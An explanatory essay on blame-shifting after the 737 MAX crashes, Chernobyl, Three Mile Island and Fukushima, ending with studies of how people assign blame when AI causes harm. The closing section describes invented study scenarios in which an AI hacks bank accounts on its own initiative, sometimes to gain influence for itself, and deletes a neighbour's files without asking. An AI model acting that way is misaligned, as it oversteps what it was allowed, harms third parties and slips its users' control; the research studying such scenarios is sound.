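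Boeing's representatives made the same case to the American Airlines pilots' union on 27 November, in a meeting the pilots recorded. One of them called MCAS "a little bit of software". When the pilots objected that a single failure could set it off, he replied that the "trained pilot" was part of the system too. By this reasoning, pilots were the backup for software that Boeing had not told them about. A union official pointed out that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". Boeing expected new software to be ready in about six weeks.

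In January 2019, while Boeing was redesigning MCAS, it proposed that pilots learn about the system only from written material, the lowest level of training the FAA recognises. Boeing claimed in a letter to the FAA that MCAS did not affect safety or the skills pilots needed. The FAA agreed on 1 March to evaluate the proposal, but warned that pilots might need more training on MCAS.

In mid-February Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed the two congressmen who would lead the House investigation. According to the House committee, he and his colleagues mostly blamed the pilots and called the crash a "one-off". Both explanations, operator error and a freak event, allowed the MAX to keep flying.

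### The FAA's own forecast

But FAA engineers had already estimated on 3 December 2018 that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, even with the emergency instructions in force. That is about one crash every two years, with more than 2,900 deaths in total.

This estimate is the most damaging number in the affair, but it assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and fewer than 400 were flying when the second one crashed. The FAA also expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. These figures imply roughly one crash for every 10,000 aircraft-years of service. The fleet would have built up about 250 aircraft-years between December and July, so the chance of another crash before the fix was only 2 or 3 per cent. An official who saw that figure could have decided to wait without thinking he was risking thousands of lives.

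The problem with the engineers' calculation is that they assumed only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If one in ten failed, the same calculation would put the chance of a crash before July at about one in four.

The FAA had little basis for such confidence. Two crews had faced the fault by then, and one had crashed. Neither crew had seen the bulletin, so it was reasonable to expect later crews to do better, but nobody had measured how much better. Boeing's simulator tests couldn't show this because they had left out most of the warnings.

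The House committee could not determine which of the FAA's leaders had seen the forecast. Bahrami told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes.

### Grounding the aircraft before anyone knew the cause

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off on 10 March. China's regulator grounded the MAX the next day because two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off. By the end of 12 March, regulators in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Malaysia, Singapore and other countries had done the same. The European Union's aviation safety agency said it could not rule out a common cause.

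None of them knew what had happened on Flight 302. Investigators had not yet read its flight recorders, and Ethiopia did not publish a preliminary report until April.

The FAA lacked the same information but drew the opposite conclusion. On the evening of 12 March, its acting head, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He added that no other regulator had given the FAA data that would justify a grounding.

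The data came the next morning, when Boeing staff called Bahrami and showed him that the flight paths of the two aircraft looked alike when overlaid. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage which showed that the wing flaps were retracted, as they must be for MCAS to start. Bahrami told Elwell that they had to ground the fleet, and the FAA did so that afternoon. The evidence made a common cause likely but did not prove one. Like China, the FAA acted before anyone had established the cause, though it did so two days later and with somewhat more evidence.

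US airlines could not fly passengers on the MAX until the FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from both angle-of-attack vanes and to move the stabiliser only once each time that angle rose too high. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots.

### What the investigators found

Three official inquiries examined Boeing's explanation, each for a different purpose. Indonesia's investigators were trying to explain one crash, and the NTSB was looking for weaknesses in how the FAA approves aircraft. The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff as part of an investigation of Boeing and the FAA, is the most critical of both.

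| Account | Pilots | Design | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, November 2018 | An existing checklist covers the problem | No fault admitted | Repeated repairs had not fixed the aircraft |
| NTSB, September 2019 | Did not respond as Boeing had assumed | Boeing never tested all the warnings together | Not examined |
| KNKT, October 2019 | Poor communication and manual flying contributed | MCAS relied on one sensor and on wrong assumptions about pilots | Nobody caught the miscalibrated sensor, and the logs were incomplete |
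| House committee, September 2020 | Boeing and the FAA had overemphasised their role | Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight both failed | Several missed chances to catch the sensor |

The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors. Five concern Boeing's assumptions, the aircraft's design or the pilots' manuals, and only one concerns how the crew of Flight 610 flew. According to Malaysiakini, investigator Nurcahyo Utomo told reporters that if one of the nine "hadn't occurred, maybe the accident wouldn't have occurred". He was describing but-for causes, and he repeatedly refused to pick a main one.

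Boeing's early account was therefore more incomplete than false. Lion Air had made serious mistakes. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) noted that the airline should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults, and that 31 pages were missing from its October maintenance logs.

### The case that training mattered

Some people who knew a lot about flying thought the inquiries had put too little blame on the pilots. Sam Graves, a pilot and the House committee's senior Republican, said in May 2019 that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the emergency. William Langewiesche, a journalist and former professional pilot, argued in the New York Times Magazine that September that both crews had failed at basic airmanship, though he also criticised Boeing's design.

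Those who blamed the pilots had some evidence. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) listed poor pilot performance and poor cockpit teamwork among the Indonesian investigators' findings. The investigators also found that the crew's weaknesses had shown up in training. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault and saved everyone aboard.

Flight 302 further supports the argument because its crew had the warning that Lion Air's pilots lacked. They discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down when they did. Without the stabiliser's motor, they had to keep pulling hard to stay level. Boeing's bulletin had mentioned that pilots could relieve this force with the motor before switching it off. The crew seem to have turned the motor back on about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS lowered the nose again. The NTSB published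 comments on Ethiopia's final report in January 2023. It blamed MCAS, but also the crew's handling of the stabiliser and engine power, and the airline's failure to prepare its pilots.

This is a reasonable argument for better training, but it does not justify Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. The NTSB compared the two crashes with the earlier Lion Air flight and found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing expected. The crew that landed safely had an extra pilot to help and took several attempts to find a solution. One of Boeing's own well-trained test pilots had also responded too slowly.

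Boeing had also worked hard to keep training short, because simulator sessions would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines to adopt. Internal messages Boeing released in 2020 showed that Lion Air considered simulator training in 2017 and that Boeing talked the airline out of it. That training might not have helped with MCAS, which the manuals did not mention. But if poor training helped cause the crashes, Boeing was partly responsible for that too.

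### Would regulators have grounded it sooner?

If Boeing and the FAA had not blamed the pilots, the FAA might still have let the MAX fly after the first crash. No regulator grounded it in 2018, not even Indonesia's, which could have drawn attention away from an Indonesian airline by doing so. Regulators do not usually ground a new type of aircraft after one accident, and this crash had several possible explanations. In late November, Utomo told reporters that it was "too early to conclude" whether the anti-stall system had contributed, according to the German broadcaster DW. The preliminary report found that the aircraft had not been airworthy on its previous flight, when the crew carried on to Jakarta with the control column shaking.

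But FAA officials relied on more than a lack of evidence. Dickson told the House committee at a hearing that the agency had not known the root cause. He later wrote that when the FAA issued its emergency instructions, it had already decided that MCAS needed a design change. Committee staff asked Bahrami whether he was alarmed to learn that MCAS relied on one sensor and that Boeing had not reassessed the system's risks after making it more powerful. He said no, because the cockpit's design "was based on pilot intervention and action". He also agreed that the FAA had decided the changes could wait.

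That is close to an admission that trust in pilots kept the MAX flying. Trusting pilots is a little different from blaming them, since Boeing and the FAA had trusted them to handle an MCAS failure long before anyone crashed. But each idea supported the other. If any competent crew could stop MCAS, the Lion Air crew must have been at fault, and if they were at fault, the next crew would probably cope. The figure of one pilot in 100 in the FAA's forecast reflected the same belief.

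The FAA also had options between doing nothing and grounding the fleet. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people use machines, told the committee that the emergency instructions did not name or explain MCAS, or require training on it. The FAA could have corrected these omissions by December, without waiting for more evidence about the crash. It might also have told airlines about the ten-second test if Boeing had shared it. Blaming pilots probably did more to delay these steps than to prevent a grounding. Nobody can know whether the steps would have saved Flight 302, but its crew identified the right switches, so practice in using them might have been enough.

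Pilot blame explains much less about the three days after the second crash. The FAA changed its mind within hours of seeing the flight data, which fits with the idea that it had mainly lacked evidence. China and Europe differed from the FAA mainly in that, when unsure, they grounded the aircraft until someone showed that it was safe, rather than waiting for evidence of danger.

### The case against Boeing, and against one of its pilots

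Boeing continued to fault the pilots after the second crash. In April 2019 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the pilots had not "completely" followed procedures. But US prosecutors were looking for someone inside the company to blame.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge was based on the conduct of two Boeing technical pilots, who dealt with the FAA over manuals and training and had misled it about changes to MCAS, according to the Fifth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with the agreement. The agreement included a statement that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated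 it.

The only person to face trial was Mark Forkner, the 737's former chief technical pilot, who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manuals. He told a colleague in a 2016 message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him how much more powerful they had made MCAS. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. Like the two supervisors on the Deepwater Horizon, he was a fairly junior employee, and no senior executive faced charges.

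Forkner's acquittal did not undo Boeing's agreement, but in May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken it by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. In May 2025 prosecutors offered to drop the case if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion. The offer also let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025).

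O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" to keep the flying public safe (Insurance Journal, 2026). The victims' families appealed to the Fifth Circuit and lost on 31 March 2026. Their lawyer complained that the court had called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature in 2023 and now found it too late (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

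In its March ruling, the Fifth Circuit attributed both crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. That explanation matches the criminal charge, which was about what Boeing told the FAA, not whether the aircraft was safe. The criminal case never required prosecutors to prove that MCAS was badly designed, or Boeing to defend the design before a jury.

Boeing took a different position in the civil courts. In November 2021 it accepted sole liability for compensating the families of Flight 302's victims and admitted that the aircraft had been unsafe. In return, the families gave up punitive damages, which a jury can add as a punishment. The remaining trials have been about how much each family should receive. In one, a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For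 Boeing Crash*.

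## When does shifting the blame fail?

After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing and the FAA relied on pilots to prevent another, until a second plane crashed. In other cases, convenient explanations failed without a second disaster. After the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, people who had designed, built or run the plants blamed the operators or nature. Later inquiries rejected those explanations or found them incomplete.

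### Chernobyl's control rods

On 26 April 1986, Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of its backup power supply. That August, Soviet scientists told foreign experts in Vienna that the staff had caused the accident by breaking several rules in an extremely unlikely combination.

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found the Soviet account, which emphasized human error, plausible and did not look for another. Soviet experts helped prepare INSAG's first report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), and the group warned that some details would probably prove wrong. Western nuclear companies also had reasons to accept the Soviet account. According to Nuclear Engineering International, their spokesmen repeated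 its emphasis on human error while assuring the public that Western reactors were different.

Six years later INSAG changed its mind. Its second report, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), explained that the reactor's emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction instead of stopping it. Operators shut down a reactor by lowering control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. At Chernobyl almost every rod had a length of graphite hanging beneath it, with 1.25 metres of water below the graphite when the rod was fully raised. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed aside the water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, and the reaction sped up at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

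The reactor had another dangerous flaw. In its state that night, extra steam in the core sped up the reaction, which made more steam.

Engineers had discovered the problem with the rods in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them. The Soviet delegation did not mention it in Vienna. Foreign analysts worked it out later, when some of them could not reproduce the power surge from the Soviet figures and looked for another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987.

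In 1991 a commission appointed by the Soviet nuclear regulator revealed that the government's own inquiry had received reports of some design defects by early June 1986, more than two months before the Vienna meeting. The commission also contrasted the official position, that the staff were to blame, with the changes that every plant with this type of reactor had begun making immediately after the accident. Psychologists had also found Chernobyl's staff no better and no worse than those at other Soviet plants, so there was little reason to think a different crew would have been safer.

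INSAG withdrew or softened several of its accusations against the operators:

- It had said that the rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts. No such rule existed.
- The operators had switched off the emergency cooling system, but the test plan required this and the chief engineer had approved it.
- They had blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, as normal procedures required at low power.
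- They had left too few rods in the core, which did break a rule. But the equipment that calculated the figure stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce it.

INSAG did not clear the operators, though. When they could not reach the planned power of 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot and ran it at 200, which INSAG considered the worst thing they did. INSAG also accepted that people might never know whether the rods had set off the final surge, but argued that this hardly mattered, since the rods' flaw could have caused the accident and the designers had known about it for years.

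This is a sound argument about prevention, but it came after a Soviet court had sent Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, to prison. In a 1995 article for Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov complained that even the revised report repeated an error about the cooling water that he had pointed out to the IAEA in 1987.

### Operator error at Three Mile Island

Babcock and Wilcox blamed the operators for the accident at Three Mile Island. The operators' employer, Metropolitan Edison, showed visitors a film that blamed equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator mistakes, according to Time's *Human error is to blame*.

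President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, released seven months after the accident, agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it concluded that blaming "operator error" did "not speak to the fundamental causes of the accident", and examined what had confused the operators. Physics Today reported that the commission blamed "people-related problems" more than equipment, but did not mean only the people in the control room.

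Other investigators mostly agreed. *Three Mile Island* (1980), by Congress's auditors at GAO, compared eight investigations and found that most of the investigators blamed a combination of faulty equipment, poor training, poor design and inadequate procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about many of these weaknesses for some time but had considered most of them unimportant. Operator error was still one of several causes, but that made it much less useful to a manufacturer trying to shift the blame.

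### "Beyond expectations" at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast and cut off power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), maintained that the disaster was "beyond expectations". TEPCO had a better case than most companies that blame a freak event, because the earthquake that caused the tsunami was one of the largest ever recorded.

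That October, Japan's parliament created the country's first independent commission of this kind, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC). According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the commission could request documents and ask parliament to use its own powers to obtain them. It held 900 hours of hearings and surveyed plant workers and displaced residents.

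In July 2012 the commission called the accident "clearly man-made". DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012) reported that the commission found the direct causes foreseeable. The commission also found that TEPCO and its regulators had had several chances to protect the plant. They had instead "deliberately postponed" decisions, according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). TEPCO's own staff had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of about 15 metres could hit the plant, which was built to withstand less than six.

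The commission also warned that the earthquake might have damaged the plant before the tsunami arrived. This possibility mattered for every reactor in Japan, because a higher sea wall does not protect against shaking. Later investigations did not support the warning, so the official inquiry was not right about everything either.

The commission's verdict did not settle who was personally at fault, since it traced the accident to organisations and regulation, not to the competence of particular people. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of negligence because it was not convinced that they could have foreseen such a large tsunami. The argument that the tsunami was unforeseeable had failed as a defence of the company's conduct, but it still worked for the executives in a criminal trial, where prosecutors had to prove individual guilt.

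### What changed the explanation

The table lists these accidents alongside Bhopal, Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX. Its times start from the first convenient explanation, not from the disaster.

| Disaster | First explanation | Later finding | Time between | What was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Operators (manufacturer, 1979) | Operators, but also design, training and regulation | 5 months | The damaged reactor for good, its twin until 1985 |
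| Bhopal | Possible sabotage (company, 1985) | Careless maintenance, then negligence by Indian managers | 9 months (scientists), 25 years (court) | The Bhopal plant, but not the chemical elsewhere |
| Chernobyl | Operators (Soviet government, 1986) | Reactor design and poor safety culture, as well as operators | 6 years | The destroyed reactor, and the last one at the site in 2000 |
| Deepwater Horizon | Mostly contractors (BP, 2010) | Failures across the industry, then 67 per cent BP's fault | 4 months (commission), 4 years (court) | Deepwater drilling in the Gulf, for under 5 months |
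| Fukushima | Unforeseeable tsunami (TEPCO, 2011) | Foreseeable, man-made disaster | 16 months | The plant for good, Japan's other reactors for a time |
| 737 MAX | Pilots and maintenance (Boeing, 2018) | Design and wrong assumptions about pilots, among other causes | 10 to 11 months | The aircraft type, for 20 months in the US |

Official findings came fastest after Deepwater Horizon and Three Mile Island, where one company had reason to contradict another. They took longest after Chernobyl, where the Soviet state had designed, run and regulated the reactor and then investigated the accident, so no rival firm had both the files and a reason to publish them. Conflict between companies plausibly speeds up official findings, but six cases are too few to establish this, and tight presidential deadlines may also explain the speed of the two American commissions.

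A second similar event is strong evidence only if someone connects it with the first. The two MAX crashes were impossible to miss, but far fewer people had noticed the earlier mistakes at Davis-Besse and in the North Sea, or the 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor of the Chernobyl type. Chernobyl's operators did not know what had caused that accident.

Foreign experts helped after the MAX crashes but at first made little difference after Chernobyl. China could ground Boeing's aircraft without seeing Boeing's files, but INSAG had to explain a reactor it knew about mainly from the people defending it. Its first report gave their explanation international approval. Independent simulations did more to correct the record because analysts could check the Soviet account against physics.

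Legal powers matter most when the best evidence is inside the company. The House committee's investigation found the record of the ten-second simulator test, and the Deepwater Horizon litigation let a judge examine all three companies' conduct. No comparable investigation or litigation tested Union Carbide's sabotage theory.

The table also has selection bias. Famous failures of blame-shifting are easy to find because somebody reopened the case. If a company blames a technician and everyone believes it, the accident enters the records as the technician's mistake and no historian writes about it. Some of those explanations will also be true. The six disasters here therefore can't show how often blame-shifting works. To find out, a researcher would need to start with every accident of a certain kind and see how many of the first explanations survived a proper investigation.

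### Does denial help in the meantime?

People facing blame often concede in stages. Hood, Jennings and Copeland, in *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, examined 106 responses by four heads of government to scandals about their own conduct, including Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. They expected the leaders to first deny the problem, then admit it but deny responsibility, and accept responsibility only when nothing else worked.

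The leaders partly followed this order. They denied the problem 63 times, admitted it without accepting responsibility 21 times, and accepted responsibility 22 times. Denials usually came within ten days, while half of the acceptances of responsibility took more than a month. After about 40 days, the leaders no longer followed the order.

To see whether these responses worked, the researchers scored newspaper articles from 0 (neutral) to 5 (most hostile) and added up the scores for each day. Responses in general did not reduce the next day's total. But when leaders accepted responsibility in person, the total was about six points lower than expected. That is a large drop, since the average day scored about two and the worst days scored over 30. However, leaders may choose to accept responsibility when there is little left to reveal, which would make doing so look more effective than it is.

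*Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) followed six newspapers for about 100 days after two organisational failures, in which exam authorities issued wrong grades or failed to issue them, in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002. Ministers took 14 days in Scotland and 18 in England to accept responsibility fully. In Scotland, none of the 11 responses tested changed the next day's criticism. In England, seven of 12 did. Two early attempts at rebuttal increased criticism, and five other responses reduced it. Four of those five included an apology or a promise to put things right.

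Ministers who blamed subordinates risked running out of people to dismiss, and a dismissed official who knew what had happened might speak out against them. The head of the Scottish exam agency resigned on the third day, so ministers had nobody obvious to dismiss when the criticism continued. In England, the education minister sacked the head of the exam regulator, who then made damaging allegations about ministers' involvement. The minister resigned less than four weeks later.

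Experiments on companies have produced conflicting results. *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication* (Coombs, Holladay and Claeys, 2016) reports two experiments on management misconduct. A company that denied responsibility suffered more reputational damage and caused more anger if an official finding later held it responsible. In that situation, taking positive action worked better than denial or silence.

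In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked participants how much they trusted a company accused of corruption. Participants trusted it more after a denial than after an apology, even when the evidence against it was strong.

Both results may be right. An official finding leaves much less room for doubt than strong evidence does. A company that apologises for corruption also admits dishonesty, whereas one that apologises for a faulty valve need only admit a mistake. Wording could also explain some of the difference. *Crisis response strategy manipulation*, a review of such experiments, found that researchers had presented apologies and scapegoating in different ways. If official findings are what make denial backfire, a company that expects no inquiry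 has a good reason to deny everything.

Blaming an employee instead of a technical fault can backfire on an organisation. Aerossurance's *Psychology of Blame* describes two 2004 studies by Charles Naquin and Terri Kurtzberg. In one, participants read a fictional news report that blamed a train collision on either a technical fault or the driver. In the other, university computer users heard that either a machine or a person had caused a real internet outage. In both studies, people held the organisation more responsible when they were told the cause was human error. The researchers suggested that a person's mistake makes it easier to imagine how the accident could have been avoided.

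This result may apply less to manufacturers. Boeing blamed pilots who worked for airlines, and Babcock and Wilcox blamed operators who worked for a power company. Neither manufacturer was blaming its own staff, so neither had to explain why it had hired or trained them badly.

### Losing the argument and keeping the technology

Boin and colleagues compared 15 disputes over crises and tracked what happened to officeholders separately from what happened to their policies. The same distinction applies to companies, which can lose the argument about what caused an accident, pay compensation and still keep selling the machine.

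In all six disasters, regulators or owners began the main withdrawals before the later findings appeared. The FAA grounded the MAX before anyone had established why Flight 302 crashed. The government had already lifted the ban on deepwater drilling when the president's commission reported, and Japan's last working reactor had stopped two months before the parliamentary inquiry reported. These withdrawals depended more on immediate fear and uncertainty than on who was eventually blamed.

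The later findings had more influence on what changed before the technology returned. Blaming a design usually leads people to demand repairs, and a company that can offer a convincing repair may not need an excuse. Kemeny's commission asked for major reforms, but the industry was relieved that it did not ask for a halt to new nuclear licences.

Even Chernobyl's reactor design stayed in use after the accident. Soviet authorities told INSAG that they had replaced the control rods, cut their insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and added a faster emergency system with 24 extra rods. They also reported changing the fuel and adding neutron absorbers to the core so that extra steam would speed up the reaction less. Three other reactors at Chernobyl went back into service, and the last ran until December 2000. Russia still operates several reactors of the same type.

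## Whom do people blame when an AI system causes harm?

People accuse AI systems of making bad decisions, which nobody did with the relief valve at Three Mile Island. American courts, however, cannot hold an AI system at fault or make it pay. Researchers usually study how people assign blame by describing an invented accident and asking participants to rate or divide the blame. The answers depend heavily on whether a person or the AI chose the harmful act, which the parties to a real dispute may disagree about.

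### Who chose to hack the bank?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes five experiments that used variations on one story. A man asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

British and American participants, recruited online, rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution, which is a version of the but-for test.

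In the first experiment, 50 people read that Brown had not asked for anything illegal and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the accounts. Their average blame rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for Brown. About a quarter of their written explanations mentioned intention or foresight, and a fifth mentioned the AI's autonomy.

The second experiment divided about 160 people among three versions of the story:

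- **Low AI agency:** Brown tells the AI to get the money by breaking into accounts at the bank.
- **Medium AI agency:** Brown asks only for money, and the AI chooses to hack the accounts, as in the first experiment.
- **High AI agency:** Brown gives no instruction. He mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign, and the AI decides to gather money to increase its own influence.

When Brown ordered the hack, his blame score was 87 and the AI's was 47. When the AI chose the hack, Brown's score fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The scores hardly changed in the high-agency version, where the AI also chose the goal. Brown still scored 49, even though he had only talked about his plans. People blamed an AI that sought power for itself about as much as one that took a criminal shortcut to please its user, although the first is surely more alarming.

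In the low-agency version, participants blamed Brown almost twice as much as the AI, even though they thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without Brown as without the AI. Their blame ratings therefore did not simply follow the but-for test.

The wording of the stories may have exaggerated the swing. Brown is "a malicious user" in the low-agency version, while the AI "took the initiative" in the medium one. Some participants may have reacted to these phrases as much as to the facts.

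In their third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles and recruited another 160 people. When the AI ordered Brown to hack the bank and he obeyed, participants gave him a blame score of 87 and the AI 57. When the AI told him only to make money and he chose the hack himself, they gave him 94 and the AI 26. People judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same act, as an AI that chose to hack the bank scored 74, compared with Brown's 94. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people consider an AI less free than a human to refuse an order, but they did not measure this directly.

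### A careless developer and a divided machine

The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In the low-agency version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the medium-agency version, the developer had not tested the system properly, and Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked.

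The fifth experiment left the developer out and described the AI as two parts, a language model that interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. Each of these experiments again recruited 160 people. The table gives the average blame ratings from the three experiments that varied the AI's role.

| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
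| User ordered the hack | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| AI chose the hack | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| AI chose the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | Not mentioned |
| User ordered the hack, developer ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chose the hack, developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User ordered the hack, AI described as two parts | 93 | 48 (model), 50 (tool) | Not mentioned |
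| AI chose the hack, AI described as two parts | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | Not mentioned |

Some philosophers and lawyers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which an AI acts so independently that no human can fairly be held responsible for what it does. The participants saw no such gap. When the AI chose the hack, they blamed the developer more than the AI, even though the AI had carried out the crime.

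When the AI had chosen the hack, adding the careless developer to the story lowered the blame on Brown from 50 to 36, even though the story also gave people a new reason to blame Brown, who had left the AI unsupervised. The AI's score fell by only five points, which could easily be chance. When Brown had ordered the hack, adding the developer made no difference to Brown's score.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human suspect reduces the blame placed on other humans but not on the AI. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. When they tested directly whether the user's score had fallen by more than the AI's, the difference was not statistically significant. They also compared two groups recruited for separate experiments, with average ages of about 38 and 46.

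Dividing the AI had a larger effect on blame for the user, which fell from 50 to 28. Blame for the AI's two parts averaged about 75, almost the same as for the undivided AI. Nobody told participants that the scores had to add up to a fixed total, so they could have blamed everyone heavily. A user's lawyer might reasonably conclude that telling a jury how many components the system has would help the user.

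Participants blamed the developer about equally whether it had ignored a known danger or failed to look for one. But they thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm if it had tested its system (81 versus 62). This could discourage testing, because courts often ask whether a harm was foreseeable before they hold anyone liable.

### Where does the AI's share go?

Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame the AI as much as they liked. A jury cannot, so somebody else has to take whatever share of the fault jurors would have given it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the movement of this share to the user or the victim *blame leakage*, and tested for it with 199 American mock jurors. Each juror judged two of four invented accidents, all with losses of $100,000:

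- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan cloned an influencer's voice and posted the recordings online. A scammer used one to persuade her husband that she had been kidnapped.
- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition followed an AI's diet, ignoring its advice to see a doctor, along with a fasting schedule that a friend had added. The fasting damaged his kidneys.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system. The company trained the system on it, other users extracted long passages, and the author lost his book deal.
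- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asked an AI to speed up his website. It deleted old files from a server he shared with a neighbour's electronics shop, without asking him first.

In every story, the company that developed the AI also deployed it. Before they began, the jurors learned that a party is legally at fault only if it failed to take reasonable care, reasonable care would probably have prevented the harm, and that kind of harm was foreseeable.

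The jurors in the experiment first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could adjust them while a calculator showed who would pay what.

In the first phase, 36 per cent of the jurors who passed the attention checks gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. They did so in nearly 40 per cent of answers about the manuscript and the lost data, but in only 16 per cent of those about the kidnapping and 10 per cent of those about the diet. The company's product had clearly contributed to the harm only in the manuscript and lost-data stories.

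Some jurors treated the AI almost as an independent contractor. One gave it 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the shop's files and gave the company none, saying the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35 per cent for the same accident but pointed out that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. How much jurors blamed the AI in the story had little to do with how far they attributed planning or feelings to the AI systems they used themselves.

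### Two ways to measure a leak

Nguyen and colleagues explain their measures using the example of three jurors considering the leaked manuscript. In the first phase, each juror assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the author, 40 per cent to the company, 35 per cent to the editor who had used the AI, and 15 per cent to the AI. The jurors then had to decide what to do with the AI's share.

*Absolute leakage* is calculated on the assumption that the company should take all of the AI's original share of the blame, which would leave the author at 10, the company at 55 and the editor at 35. It equals the increase in the victim's share plus the increase in the user's, or equivalently, the AI's original share minus the increase in the company's.

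*Proportional leakage* instead uses benchmarks in which everyone's share grows by the same factor, as if the AI had never been on the list. The three human and corporate shares added up to 85, so dividing each by 85 and multiplying by 100 gives benchmarks of 11.8 for the author, 47.1 for the company and 41.2 for the editor. The leakage is the victim's and user's combined new share minus their combined benchmark. A negative result means that the company's new share exceeded its benchmark.

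| | Victim | Company | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first, with 15% for the AI | 10% | 40% | 35% | | |
| First juror, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 | −8 |
| Second juror, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 | 0 |
| Third juror, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 | 17 |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second divided it among the remaining parties in proportion to their existing shares, so leakage was eight points by the absolute measure and zero by the proportional one. The third gave the company none of the AI's share and also cut the company's own share by ten points, so the absolute leakage was 25 points, more than the AI's original share.

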